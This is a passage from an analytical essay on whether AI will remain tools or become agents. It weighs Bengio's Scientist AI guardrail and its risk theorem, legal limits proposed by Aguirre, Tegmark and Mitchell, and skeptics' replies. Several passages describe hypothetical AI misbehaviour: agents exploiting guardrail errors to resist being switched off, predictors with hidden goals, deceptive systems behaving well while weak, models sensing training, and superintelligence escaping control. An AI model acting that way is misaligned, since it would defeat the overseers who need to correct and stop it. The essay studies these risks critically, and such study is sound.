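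If the confidence range for B's chance of harm runs from 0.0002 to 0.02, a cautious scaffold that uses the upper end would also block B at the 0.01 threshold. The hospital would be left with C, which usually fails. A vendor could avoid this result by using the middle estimate instead, and few customers would notice.

The guardrail in the theory paper compares the odds of harm if the system gives an answer with the odds if it gives none, so it doesn't block an answer because of a danger that exists anyway. This comparison assumes that doing nothing is the cautious option, but in the hospital case, doing nothing leaves the hole open for attackers. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need separate analysis, and that an agent would need a conservative default action.

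Small risks also add up. An agent that takes 1,000 independent actions, each as risky as B, has a 63% chance of causing harm at least once. The paper therefore sets a second limit on the total risk, but leaves the designers of each system to work out how the two limits should relate.

Bengio considers the threshold a choice for society, since it determines how much risk people accept, but in practice a vendor might choose it. Over 1,000 jobs like the hospital's, A would succeed 900 times and cause 50 outages, while B would succeed 800 times and cause one. Suppose the vendor earns $1,000 per success and each outage does $50,000 of damage. Raising the threshold so that the agent chooses A would earn the vendor another $100,000 and cause another $2.45 million of damage. The vendor would still gain from raising it if it had to pay less than about 4% of that added damage.

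So the competition that leads companies to build agents could also lead them to raise the threshold or define harm more narrowly. Customers may push for a low threshold and a broad definition. Bengio expects reliability to become an important selling point, and agrees with Wiblin that banks and the military might be early users. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that major insurers have balked at covering losses caused by AI, which gives businesses another reason to want a low threshold. But neither customers nor insurers have much reason to pay to reduce the risk of a disaster whose costs would mostly fall on others.

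### The theorem and its conditions

In the interview, Bengio promised a paper with mathematical guarantees, and LawZero released it on July 2, 2026. Its main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. The designers first specify a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. They then count a predictor as dangerous if using it with its guardrail on would raise the odds of that event by more than a set limit, compared with giving no answers at all. According to the theorem, at every step of training:

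probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

To find R, one would sort randomly initialized predictors into narrow bands by their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors in a band. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion.

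The proof is short. Before training, the dangerous share of each band is at most R. Training multiplies that share by at most C, so the average over all the bands afterward can't exceed C × R. Showing that C and R are small is harder, and Bengio and colleagues give arguments for this but no proof.

They argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, the guardrail monitors a mental health chatbot, and the harm is that 100 healthy users become severely ill. The guardrail would have to wrongly approve perhaps 100 critical messages to each user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, only one predictor in 10^20,000 would make them all.

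Bengio and colleagues say that this number is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But much of the argument's appeal comes from the errors being mostly unrelated. If one predictor in a million had a single flaw that made it underestimate slow psychological damage, that flaw could cause all 10,000 errors, and R would be nearer to one in a million. They also acknowledge in the paper's appendix that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the errors that make them dangerous barely increase the training loss.

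The case for a small C relies on consequence invariance. Training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers, harmful or otherwise, so it does not directly favor dangerous answers. It could still favor them by accident if they shared some feature that training does reward.

The theorem also measures danger by the ideal predictor's estimates, so it doesn't protect against hazards that the data doesn't reveal. Designers must separately check that a guardrail using the ideal predictor would keep the total risk within the limit. Nobody can calculate C or R directly. Researchers could disprove the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but a failed search wouldn't prove it.

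In the interview, Bengio calls the probability of deliberate harm "astronomically" small and speaks of 99.999% safety from deceptive behavior. He expects this if the conditions hold, but nobody has measured it in a working system. He also says the same kind of mathematics can cover the agent, but the published theorem covers only a single predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists agents built on top of the predictor among the topics of current research. So the guarantee doesn't yet extend to agents, the product Bengio thinks the world is demanding.

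The predictor may also fail to report something its network has learned, though it won't lie, according to a summary of *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, another of Bengio's talks. Some of what a network learns may be impossible to express in sentences, so a guardrail that relies on questions in English could miss it.

### Money and attention

Bengio doesn't expect training a Scientist AI to cost much more than training an ordinary model of the same size, because both would use the same networks and nearly the same data. But a competitive agent would have to be about as large as the leading models, and he estimates a full-scale version would cost billions of dollars. At the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about US$35 million from donors. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. Bengio thinks hundreds of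 millions are enough for a proof of concept, which might persuade companies or governments to pay for the rest.

Bengio considers attention a bigger obstacle than money. The leading companies could afford to try his method, but competition keeps them focused on small improvements to what they already do. A company that moved a fifth of its staff to Scientist AI would risk falling behind if the method failed. Wiblin suggested that a company already losing the race might be more willing to take that risk. Bengio found this plausible, but would prefer that a coalition of governments develop the system. The Canadian and German funding is a small step toward that.

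LawZero is therefore starting with the guardrail, which companies can add without replacing their agents. In July, Patriquin reported that LawZero had about 40 employees and hadn't settled on a final product. One of its vice-presidents said only that "maybe" it would end up with an entirely new model. Starting with the guardrail makes commercial sense, but the first product will guard agents that other companies trained, and Bengio admits that guardrails are weakest in that case.

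Even a guardrail adds to the computing cost. Wiblin estimated that a monitor as capable as the agent would roughly double it. Bengio agreed, though he thinks a specialized guardrail could be smaller. Each action the agent takes also requires computation. In the hospital example, the scaffold needs six estimates to choose among three actions. If the predictor averages each estimate over 20 possible explanations, a single decision takes 120 calculations.

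### Whether it would be as capable

Wiblin's main doubt about the system's ability was that it might understand the world well but be bad at getting things done. A few years ago, language models had a lot of knowledge but still struggled to use a web page. Fixing this took a lot of extra training, much of it reinforcement learning. Bengio once showed a group of reinforcement learning researchers a slide that read only "Reinforcement learning is evil," and he wants to avoid the method.

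Bengio would train the predictor on records of what other agents did and what happened next. It could learn which clicks usually complete a purchase without being rewarded for completing one. Gwern objected that a fixed dataset may contain no examples of success, as when it records only a robot arm's random movements. This is less of a problem now that companies have trained many agents whose successes the predictor could learn from. For a skill that no agent has learned yet, somebody would still have to do the trial and error.

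Bengio even expects Scientist AI to be more capable than current models of the same size. It would have to break its reasoning into statements and estimate the probability of each, so a persuasive but empty argument should score badly. He also thinks a system that learns causes will cope better with unfamiliar situations. Wiblin was skeptical, because companies would presumably be investing in the method if it were better. Bengio replied that companies didn't really understand it, partly because he hadn't published the mathematics. He has since published it, so this explanation will become less convincing if companies continue to ignore the method.

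LawZero plans two kinds of experiment to settle the question. One is to train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. The other is to retrain a larger existing model, which would be cheaper and produce a more capable system but lose the mathematical guarantee. LawZero has already found that most freely available models do worse on standard tests after any retraining. Bengio suspects that their developers tuned them to those tests. The drop in scores makes it harder to tell whether his method itself reduces a model's ability.

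At the time of the interview, even a "scrappy" first version was still only planned, and the theory paper contains no experiments. LawZero's research page describes a study in which existing models could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal calculations. Some training methods cause similar disturbances, so a model might be able to tell that it is being trained. This finding is a good reason to worry about current models, but it isn't evidence that Scientist AI works.

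Bengio responds to the lack of proof by arguing that the stakes are too high to rely on one approach. He compares the companies' current safety work to a game of cat and mouse in which the mouse keeps growing. He argues that even a 1% chance of catastrophe is unacceptable, without claiming that this work will fail, and that Scientist AI would cost a fraction of what companies already spend. This is a strong argument for funding the research, but a weaker one for companies to wait for the results before they release more agents.

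### How the plan uses the safety premise

The finished agent would pursue its user's goals, so Bengio now applies the argument that AI without goals is safe to the predictor inside it. LawZero's non-technical overview, *The Scientist AI*, describes the system as a suitable guardrail "precisely because it lacks ambitions of its own". If the predictor had a hidden goal, it could make a harmful plan look effective and safe. Using one network as both agent and guardrail closes the gap in ability between them, but it also means that one failure could affect both. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

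An honest predictor isn't enough to make the agent safe, either. Suppose the scaffold considers 10,000 plans, of which 100 are harmful, and the guardrail misses 1% of the harmful ones. On average, one harmful plan gets through. If that plan is the most effective, perhaps because it prevents people from interrupting the task, the scaffold will choose it. Like the basil program, the agent could then resist being switched off, in this case because of an ordinary guardrail error.

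The definition of harm has a similar weakness. Bengio and colleagues admit that defining harm well enough to withstand optimization "would, on its own, arguably already solve the alignment problem". They say their definition needn't be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail, not the predictor's training. But an agent that searches thousands of plans for the most effective one the guardrail will allow would subject the definition to that kind of optimization. Bengio hopes that the confidence ranges and joint training will prevent the agent from exploiting mistakes. The most important question to settle in the agent's mathematics is whether they can.

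The plan also can't stop anyone from deliberately removing the guardrail. Bengio now worries more about a small group using AI to establish a worldwide dictatorship than about loss of control. He thinks such a dictatorship is probably more likely, because he sees a technical way to prevent loss of control. He therefore also wants an international treaty.

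## Aguirre, Tegmark and others: keeping AI a tool by law

Other researchers who share Bengio's forecast don't expect developers to stop at tools voluntarily, so they have proposed laws that would keep AI a tool, or at least keep the most dangerous agents off the market.

Predictions that developers will build agents usually assume present incentives. Suppose a forecaster thinks that developers are 95% likely to build uncontrollable agents under today's rules and 40% likely to do so under a strict treaty, and gives the treaty a 10% chance. The overall probability is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.4, or about 90%. The forecaster can sincerely predict that developers will build such agents and still campaign for the treaty, because adopting it would lower the probability by 55 percentage points. The 90% is high mainly because the treaty is unlikely to be adopted, so it doesn't show that a treaty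 would be pointless.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre calls the supposed inevitability of superhuman AI "a choice masquerading as fate". He notes that armies could probably have developed cloned or genetically engineered soldiers by now, and chose not to. He also admits that the world has a poor record of preventing major powers from developing a technology they strongly want. The comparison is also weak because nobody expected to earn trillions of dollars from cloned soldiers.

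### Aguirre's limits on computing power and autonomy

Aguirre is executive director of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, though the essay gives his own views. He thinks the worst dangers come from systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would let developers build many systems that lack one of the three, which he calls "Tool AI". He uses the term more broadly than Karnofsky did. A self-driving car acts without asking anyone, but Aguirre wouldn't subject it to his strictest rules because it can only drive.

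His firmest limit is on computing power. Governments would forbid anyone from training a system with more than 10^27 operations, or running one at more than 10^20 operations per second. As of March 2025, no company had trained a system with that many operations.

Aguirre thinks governments could enforce this because so few companies make the necessary hardware. Only one firm builds the machines that etch advanced AI chips, and another makes the vast majority of the chips. The chips could stop working unless a remote "governor" regularly renewed their permission. The time a chip took to answer a signed message would also show roughly where it was, because the reply can't travel faster than light. Under his plan, the United States would start by asking companies to pause the largest training runs. It would then negotiate with China and other countries to create an agency like the International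 Atomic Energy Agency, while each country enforced the agreed limits at home.

Below the cap, the rules depend on how many of the three properties a system is strong in. If it is strong in two, the developer must register the training run and have independent auditors test the system before release. If it is strong in all three, a national authority must approve the safety plan before training starts. Before release, the developer must also guarantee that the risk of major harm is below an authorized level and build in an off switch that nobody can remove.

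Aguirre would also make developers of the strongest systems strictly liable, so they would have to pay for any harm even if nobody could prove negligence. The law already treats explosives and wild animals this way. Developers could return to ordinary liability by showing that their system was weak, narrow, "passive" or demonstrably safe. An agency or an accredited auditor would check the evidence.

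In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the essay, Aguirre argues that people would lose surprisingly little. Biologists with excellent tools could still speed up medicine, for example. He concedes that slower cures would be a real drawback, but thinks almost everyone would still benefit if humanity waited until it could build AGI safely. This is less reassuring for people who are already ill, since the cures may come too late for them.

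### How the rules would change a firm's choice

Suppose a company can sell two versions of a control system for chemical plants. In the supervised version, the AI proposes settings and an engineer approves them. This version earns the company $40 million a year, and its accident risk is negligible. The other version is an agent that changes the settings itself. It earns $60 million a year because customers need fewer engineers, but each year it has a 3% chance of causing an accident that does $1 billion of damage.

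Under ordinary liability, the victims have to prove the company was at fault. If they succeed one time in ten, the company expects to pay $3 million a year (0.03 × 0.1 × $1 billion). Strict liability raises this to $30 million.

| Rule | Yearly profit from the supervised tool | Expected yearly profit from the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | $40 million | $57 million |
| Strict liability, company can pay in full | $40 million | $30 million |
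| Strict liability, company can pay only $300 million | $40 million | $51 million |

Strict liability makes the tool more profitable, but only if the company can pay for the damage. A company with $300 million in assets can't lose more than that, so it expects to pay only $9 million a year and chooses the agent. This is a serious weakness if people lose control of an AI, because the damage could exceed the value of any company or leave nobody to sue. Aguirre therefore wants executives to be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases, and wants judges to be able to order a halt. He says liability is ultimately the wrong mechanism for preventing large-scale risks, and wants it mainly because governments could introduce it faster than a licensing system.

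A licence might require the company to show that the agent's yearly chance of an accident was below 0.5% before selling it. If the company couldn't, it would have to sell the tool, however few assets it had. If it could meet the standard by spending $12 million a year, a company able to pay all damages would expect $43 million from the agent (60 − 12 − 5) and would choose it again. The licence would then lead to a safer agent instead of a tool, which is a good result if the 0.5% is accurate.

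### Tegmark's safety standards

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and the president of Aguirre's institute, uses "tool" even more broadly. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he calls any AI a tool if people can control it and it helps them achieve particular goals. His examples include autonomous driving and today's military AI. An agent would qualify if people could control it, however independently it worked. Tegmark's proposal is therefore a safety test, which Bengio's agent with a built-in guardrail could pass if the mathematics worked.

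National regulators would enforce the test, much as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medicines, and companies would have to prove that their products met the standard. Tegmark wants a numerical standard. He notes that regulators require the risk of a meltdown at a nuclear reactor to be below one in a million a year. Even that might be too high for AI, since if 1,000 independent systems each had that yearly chance of escaping control, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one would escape within a century.

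Nobody can yet measure such a small risk for an advanced agent. Uuk and colleagues point out that researchers may never be able to responsibly run fully realistic tests for the most dangerous properties. A developer would need other evidence, such as a mathematical proof, and until such evidence exists, Tegmark's standard would amount to a ban on AGI. He accepts this and compares it to the rule that companies can't sell a drug before it is approved. He would apply the rules to development as well as sale, just as safety standards already cover biological research that could cause a pandemic.

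Tegmark also has some evidence that companies won't stop voluntarily. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* (2025), he reports that he invited the chief executives of all the leading US AI companies to sign a statement against superintelligence, and none did. Someone at one of the top companies told him they would have signed if they hadn't feared for their career. Tegmark now invites employees to promise to sign if, say, five or ten of their colleagues do, which is a small version of the coordination he wants from governments.

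The statement doesn't define its terms as carefully as a law would. Tegmark says this is deliberate, because experts can settle the wording once there is enough political will for a ban. The loose wording may make it easier to gather signatures, but people who agree with the statement could still disagree about which products to ban.

### A line at writing new code

Aguirre and Tegmark would allow a sufficiently safe AGI. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, oppose full autonomy even for AGI. They work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and they divide systems into five levels by how much of a program the model controls:

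- The model's output has no effect on what the program does next.
- The model chooses between paths that the developers have laid out.
- The model chooses which function to run and what to enter into it.
- The model decides which steps to take and when to stop.
- The model writes new code and runs it.

Mitchell and colleagues would forbid only the last level. They argue that risk increases with each level, but that at the first four, developers still decide which functions exist and can, for example, block communication with outsiders. A system that writes its own code could get around such limits in ways nobody foresaw.

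This line is fairly clear, but it restricts what a system can do, not its goals. The route planner that keeps travel costs down for a year would be legal on the fourth level if it uses only functions that its developers wrote, even though avoiding cancellation would help it meet its goal. A program that writes and runs a ten-line script to rename holiday photos belongs on the fifth level, which is forbidden. However, Mitchell and colleagues describe the forbidden systems as those that run code "beyond predefined constraints", so a script confined to one folder might be acceptable. The interpretation of that phrase matters a lot now that companies sell coding agents that write and run programs.

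Mitchell and colleagues support their position with a false alarm in 1980, when US computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the mistake. This is a strong argument for human control over decisions that nobody can reverse, but the effects of most code can be reversed. They also call for reliable ways to override agents and to verify that they stay within their limits. They don't say which authority should enforce the ban or what the penalty should be.

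### Bengio's coalition of states

Bengio's treaty is mostly about who controls advanced AI. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he proposes that a coalition of countries develop it safely and for the benefit of humanity, and promise not to use it to dominate one another. Companies could do much of the work, but the governments would make the final decisions. The coalition would ideally begin with democracies and eventually include the whole world.

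The treaty wouldn't forbid agents, since Bengio hopes to build a safe one himself. He would like governments to require developers to convince independent scientists that their systems are safe, and thinks a working example of a safe system would make this easier to demand. Member states would verify one another's compliance, so each could prefer the treaty to having none even if it didn't trust the others. Bengio says verification needs more technical research, but that many people think it is feasible with changes to software or chips.

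Bengio wants several governments involved because power could corrupt a single one. With ten, he argues, one bad member would find it harder to take over. Wiblin objected that the ten might join forces to oppress everyone else, or that their leaders might use the AI against their own citizens. Bengio replied that the treaty would have to state its mission and the members' commitments clearly, and admitted he couldn't guarantee success. A clear mission would do little to stop a government that had already decided to break its word. It would matter much more whether any member could run the AI without the others' consent.

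### Tools that customers can turn into agents

Because agency comes in degrees, each of these laws would need a somewhat arbitrary threshold. Laws can work with arbitrary thresholds, as speed limits do. A bigger problem is that a system can be under the threshold when the company sells it and over it an hour later, after a customer adds a short program like the one that looked after the basil plant.

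Aguirre anticipates this. He counts a system as passive only if it has very little ability to act without people "even under modest modification", which would stop a company from selling an agent in two harmless-looking parts. But Bengio's predictor might fail the same test, because it is easy to convert into an agent. LawZero would then have to qualify for ordinary liability in another way, perhaps by proving that the predictor was safe even in a customer's hands. A law against autonomy could therefore hinder one of the main attempts to build AI without goals.

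In a footnote, Aguirre admits that it may be hard to create a very capable general AI that people can't easily make autonomous. He suggests training systems to be bad at planning, or building oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Either would make the AI much less useful as an adviser. For example, a doctor who asks an oracle about a patient usually wants to know which treatment to give.

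The cap on computing power is Aguirre's best answer, because it applies no matter what a system is called. An agent that consults a predictor 10,000 times uses computing power every time. But the cap would become less effective as methods improved. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10^27 operations to train today would take about 10^25 in five years, a hundredth of the limit. The international agency could lower the cap, but it would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters of chips.

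### Whether rivals would comply

Aguirre thinks outright prohibitions have to be international, because a company that doesn't like its country's ban can move abroad. Governments would then face the same temptation to defect as companies. He mainly replies that governments have less to gain from defecting than they think.

He develops this argument in *Control Inversion*, a November 2025 paper that lists five requirements for meaningful control. People must be able to understand a system, change its goals, limit its behavior, override its decisions and shut it down. Aguirre argues that superintelligence would be too fast and complex for this. He imagines a growing company where everyone else works 50 times as fast as the chief executive. In what feels to the executive like one eight-hour day, the staff do 50 days of work, so the executive may keep the title but can't meaningfully run the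 company.

If Aguirre is right, the first country to build superintelligence would soon lose control of it, so winning the race would only determine who released it. The paper doesn't recommend any policy, but it supports Tegmark's claim that the competition is a "suicide race". Tegmark told Nextgov in 2024 that no government, including China's, has an incentive to build something that would take away all its power. He expects the United States and China to adopt safety standards out of self-interest, and then to press other countries to do the same.

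This would work only if governments were convinced. Suppose a government believes it would gain 10 if it built superintelligence and kept control of it, and lose 100 if it lost control. If it thinks it has a 90% chance of keeping control, it should hold back, because its expected result is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. At 95%, the expected result is +4.5 and it should go ahead. A small difference in confidence can decide whether a country complies, and governments will hear from many companies that have a financial interest in sounding confident.

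The argument also concerns superintelligence, so it gives countries little reason to give up weaker agents. A country that let an agent manage its warehouses could gain an economic advantage without losing power to anyone. Aguirre's tiers can accommodate this better than a general ban, since countries could agree on a firm limit at the top and still compete below it.

### The law in late 2026

Neither the European Union nor the United States appears to forbid general-purpose AI, or require a license for it, simply because it is autonomous. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans some systems and regulates others according to their risk. Aguirre criticizes it for not treating AGI or superintelligence as an unacceptable risk and for exempting military AI. The accompanying Code of Practice comes closer to the researchers' concerns, though it still allows developers to sell agents. As Uuk and colleagues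 note, it lists loss of control among four systemic risks that developers of general-purpose AI must assess and mitigate.

In 2023, a US executive order required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but the government has since rescinded it. Because the threshold was based on computing power, a company would have had to report a huge predictor but not a small agent. Rules for particular uses can restrict autonomy more directly, as they do for self-driving cars. Newer guidance on agents recommends giving them no more access than a task requires and making sure people can interrupt them, but it assumes companies will use agents.

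## Boudry, Fortnow and other skeptics: where the disagreement now lies

Many of the skeptics who predicted AI without goals don't think they have lost the argument, even though guidance on safe use now takes agents for granted. Some believe that the agents on sale have no goals in the sense that matters, and others that firms won't keep using a system they can't control. These claims are easy to confuse because some are about current systems, some are about systems that people may build later, and some are about what the market will accept.

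### Boudry on two kinds of goal

Boudry thinks people fear AI partly because they use the word "goal" for two very different things. An evolved creature has drives that it can't give up, that stay the same across situations, and that serve its survival. A digital system has narrow targets that depend on the context, and it has no self to preserve. A hungry dog looks for food without being asked, whereas a route planner looks for cheap trains only after someone types in a destination.

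Boudry makes the same distinction about deception. A moth with misleading patterns on its wings doesn't know it is deceiving anything, but its genes have an "interest" in the trick because moths that fool predators leave more offspring. A language model has no such interest in misleading a customer, since its future doesn't depend on whether the customer believes it. He therefore calls this only the appearance of deception, much as a chatbot's declaration of love is only the appearance of romance. He admits that the appearance can be worrying enough, and a customer who loses money to it loses just as much as if the model had meant to deceive.

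Boudry claims that no AI system built so far has the drives of an evolved creature. He is less confident about the future, saying only that we can't assume superintelligence will bring such drives. He quotes the AI scholar Jerry Kaplan, who sees no reason to expect a superintelligent AI to do anything but wait for input. This puts the burden of proof on the worried researchers, who have to explain where lasting goals would come from. They have offered several explanations, including reinforcement learning and long assignments, so the burden-of-proof argument doesn't settle the disagreement.

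The planner that keeps travel costs down for a year fits neither of Boudry's categories well. Its user gives it a narrow target, but it keeps working when nobody is asking it anything. Avoiding cancellation would also help it meet that target, even if it had no survival instinct. Boudry's contrast works well for dogs and chatbots, but many of the systems that worry Bengio fall between the two.

Boudry accepts one way for AI to acquire drives like an animal's. If AI systems copied themselves in the wild, natural selection might produce such drives after millions of rounds, so he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He adds that people will need "docile and fully domesticated AIs to hunt down the feral ones". An AI that hunts other AIs is an agent. Boudry draws on Drexler's essay about why AI systems don't want anything, and like Drexler he describes a world that contains agents,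 though he expects most of them to be tame.

Boudry complains that the worried side assumes agents with unified goals. Séb Krier of Google had already made this criticism of *Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the forecast *AI 2027*. The group replied that its scenario contains many AIs with different goals. Boudry points out that this doesn't answer the criticism. Each AI could still have unified goals. The group also argued that engineers at AI companies talk about their models' motivations because doing so helps them predict what the models will do. That is a better reply, since it doesn't depend on what the models are like inside.

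### Fortnow on machines that follow instructions

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow objects to saying that AI wants things in *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. He is responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that we can reason about an advanced AI as though it had desires. Fortnow thinks of any computer as a Turing machine, which reads its input and memory, follows simple instructions and produces an output, without wanting anything.

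Simple instructions can produce behavior that nobody understands. Fortnow cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can determine from a program's code whether its output will have a given property. He thinks people mistake this unpredictability for evidence of desire. If an AI seems to pursue a goal, he considers that "a property of its training" and not a sign of independent agency.

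Fortnow's argument applies to every computer, present or future, so it is broader than Boudry's. But it concerns the nature of computers, and no prediction about their behavior follows from it. The worried researchers can agree with Fortnow about desire and keep their argument, because what they call a goal doesn't require desire. Several readers of Fortnow's post also asked whether human brains do anything other than compute. If they don't, computation can produce something that at least looks very much like wanting.

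Rice's theorem isn't very reassuring anyway, because if people can't in general tell what a program will do by reading it, they also can't tell that it will never do harm. Engineers can prove things about particular programs, but nobody has done this for a large language model's behavior as a whole. Fortnow worries more that people will misuse AI or trust it too much, and he thinks people can reduce these risks while continuing to develop AI.

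Bau (2026) offers a gentler version of the same idea, comparing AI to a plant that grows toward the sun. However good AI becomes at predicting outcomes and recommending actions, he writes, it will remain "a process that optimizes, not a subject that decides". This claim is partly moral, since Bau thinks people should decide what the world ought to be like because they are the ones who live and die in it. He also says we have a choice in how we build AI, so his essay supports tool AI as an ideal but doesn't predict that companies will choose it.

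### What firms will put up with

The most useful skeptical argument for forecasting is that buyers will have little reason to choose poorly controlled AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that people and organizations will keep control of advanced AI, mainly because of market forces. They write that "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense".

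Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Gwern that if a person has to approve every action, either the person will end up approving without checking or the product will lose to a less safe one. But they think companies have many other ways to control a system. For example, a firm that uses an agent to pay its suppliers can give it access to invoices but not to payroll, delay each payment by a day so that someone can reverse it, and have a simpler program freeze the account if spending suddenly doubles. The agent can ask a person about unusual invoices and pay the rest without waiting for approval.

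They also think that companies will test a system on minor tasks before they trust it with important ones. Their example is a robot that someone sends to the store for paperclips "as quickly as possible". If it takes this literally and steals them, its owner will switch it off and have it redesigned before it gets the chance to turn the world into paperclips. This is a good answer to the old story of a brilliant machine that misunderstands a simple request, but a weaker one to the possibility of a system that understands the request and behaves well while it has little power. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss such deception and regard it as an engineering problem. They expect developers to have advantages in detecting it, such as being able to examine the system's internals and use other AI to help.

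Their main evidence comes from self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its license and fell behind. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and the company had to sell the unit. They believe safety helped cause these results. These are only a handful of companies, though, and the industry is unusually favorable to their argument because a car crash is easy to see and to blame on someone, and regulators could revoke a license.

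Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe social media as a case that went differently. Researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms cause, and competition from TikTok pushed other platforms to rely on them more. The harm from an agent that slowly corrupts a company's records would probably be more like that of social media than that of a car crash. Even in medicine, the market can be slow to reject a bad product. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a sepsis prediction tool that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. They use this to explain why hospitals adopt AI slowly, but doctors discovered the problem only after hospitals had started using the tool.

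The argument also covers only some of the people who might use agents. The essay explicitly excludes military AI, although military competition is one of Bengio's main reasons for expecting a race. The argument doesn't cover criminals either. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can do harm without waiting for an organization to slowly adopt the technology. They recommend preparing for attacks, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and power grids find security flaws in their software.

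The AI Futures Project argues that they focus on the wrong adopters. According to *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its reply to the essay, the most aggressive adopters determine how fast AI spreads, not the most careful. The group is most concerned with governments, militaries and the AI companies themselves. An AI company faces little regulation and knows how to use its own models, so it can adopt them without waiting for hospitals to be convinced. If the group is right, agents could become dangerous while most firms were still running cautious trials.

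### What sharing the safety premise does

A simple formula separates the safety premise from the forecast:

total risk = P(agents) × P(catastrophe given agents) + P(no agents) × P(catastrophe given no agents)

Suppose a skeptic and a worried researcher both put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2 if people build agents and 0.001 if they don't. If the skeptic thinks there is a 5% chance that people will build agents, the skeptic's estimate of the total risk is 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 1.1%. If the worried researcher thinks the chance is 95%, the researcher's estimate is 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.001, or about 19%. These estimates differ by a factor of about 17 only because the two disagree about how likely people are to build agents.

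Persuading people that AI without goals is safe does little to reassure them if they expect agents everywhere. If AI without goals were ten times as dangerous, with a risk of 1%, the skeptic's total risk estimate would rise from 1.1% to about 2%, while the worried researcher's would stay at about 19%.

Companies now sell agents, so P(agents) should be close to 1 for both sides. The second half of the formula is then close to zero, and the total is roughly the risk from agents. A skeptic who wants to keep a total of 1.1% has to believe that agents carry a 1.1% risk instead of 20%, which is about 18 times lower. The argument that AI without goals is safe doesn't justify that reduction.

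The skeptic may have a good justification, however. The 20% risk estimate might have been for a superintelligent system with plans of its own, while the agents on sale fix software and book hotels. It would be unfair to make the skeptic concede that agents exist in the ordinary sense and then apply an estimate meant for something far more alarming.

### Three forecasts in one

The prediction that "AI will be agents" combines three claims, each harder to establish than the one before: developers will build agents, users will give them real work, and those agents will have lasting goals of their own.

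Boudry can accept that developers build agents and users rely on them. He only has to deny that the agents will have lasting goals of their own, at least as long as people keep AI from evolving in the wild. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to build and use agents, though they think organizations will take decades to hand over the most consequential work. They can leave open whether agents will have lasting goals, because they expect controls to limit the damage an agent can do. Fortnow denies that AI has wants but doesn't forecast how people will use it, so his argument is compatible with any amount of adoption.

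For Bengio's forecast to come true, developers must build agents and somebody must give them important work. The forecast doesn't depend entirely on the agents having goals of their own, since a user can supply a dangerous goal or assign a task that lasts for a year. But if an agent had lasting goals of its own, the danger would be much worse, because the agent could hide its intentions from everyone, including the user. In the AI Futures Project's forecast, the users could mostly be researchers at AI companies, so slow adoption by hospitals and banks would hardly affect it.

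Suppose both sides think there is a 99% chance that developers build advanced agents and, if they do, a 90% chance that users give them important work. The skeptic gives a 5% chance that those agents have lasting goals, and the worried researcher gives 80%. The chance of all three is about 4.5% for the skeptic and 71% for the worried researcher. If the risk is 20% when all three are true and 0.1% otherwise, their total risks are about 1% and 14%. Nearly all of the difference now comes from whether they think agents will have goals of their own.

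But 0.001 is a very low risk for agents that do real work. The worried researchers conceded that AI without goals was safe. They never said this about agents that pursue whatever goal their owner chooses, so a skeptic who relies on that concession for such agents is misapplying it. If those agents carry a risk of 0.02, the skeptic's total rises to 2.6%, and most of it comes from agents without lasting goals.

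### Yudkowsky and Soares on ability and wanting

Yudkowsky and Soares deny that developers can choose to build a very capable AI that remains a tool. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for their book, they write that developers grow AI rather than craft it, and so can't make it docile just by wishing. They expect AI to become more driven as developers train it to be more effective. Like Bengio, they see strong demand for agents, but even if that demand collapsed, they would expect a sufficiently capable "tool" to start behaving like an agent.

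Soares had explained the reasoning in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). He defines wanting entirely by behavior. A system "wants" an outcome if it brings it about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might reasonably start to talk about its goals if it spat out the oranges someone had put in, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

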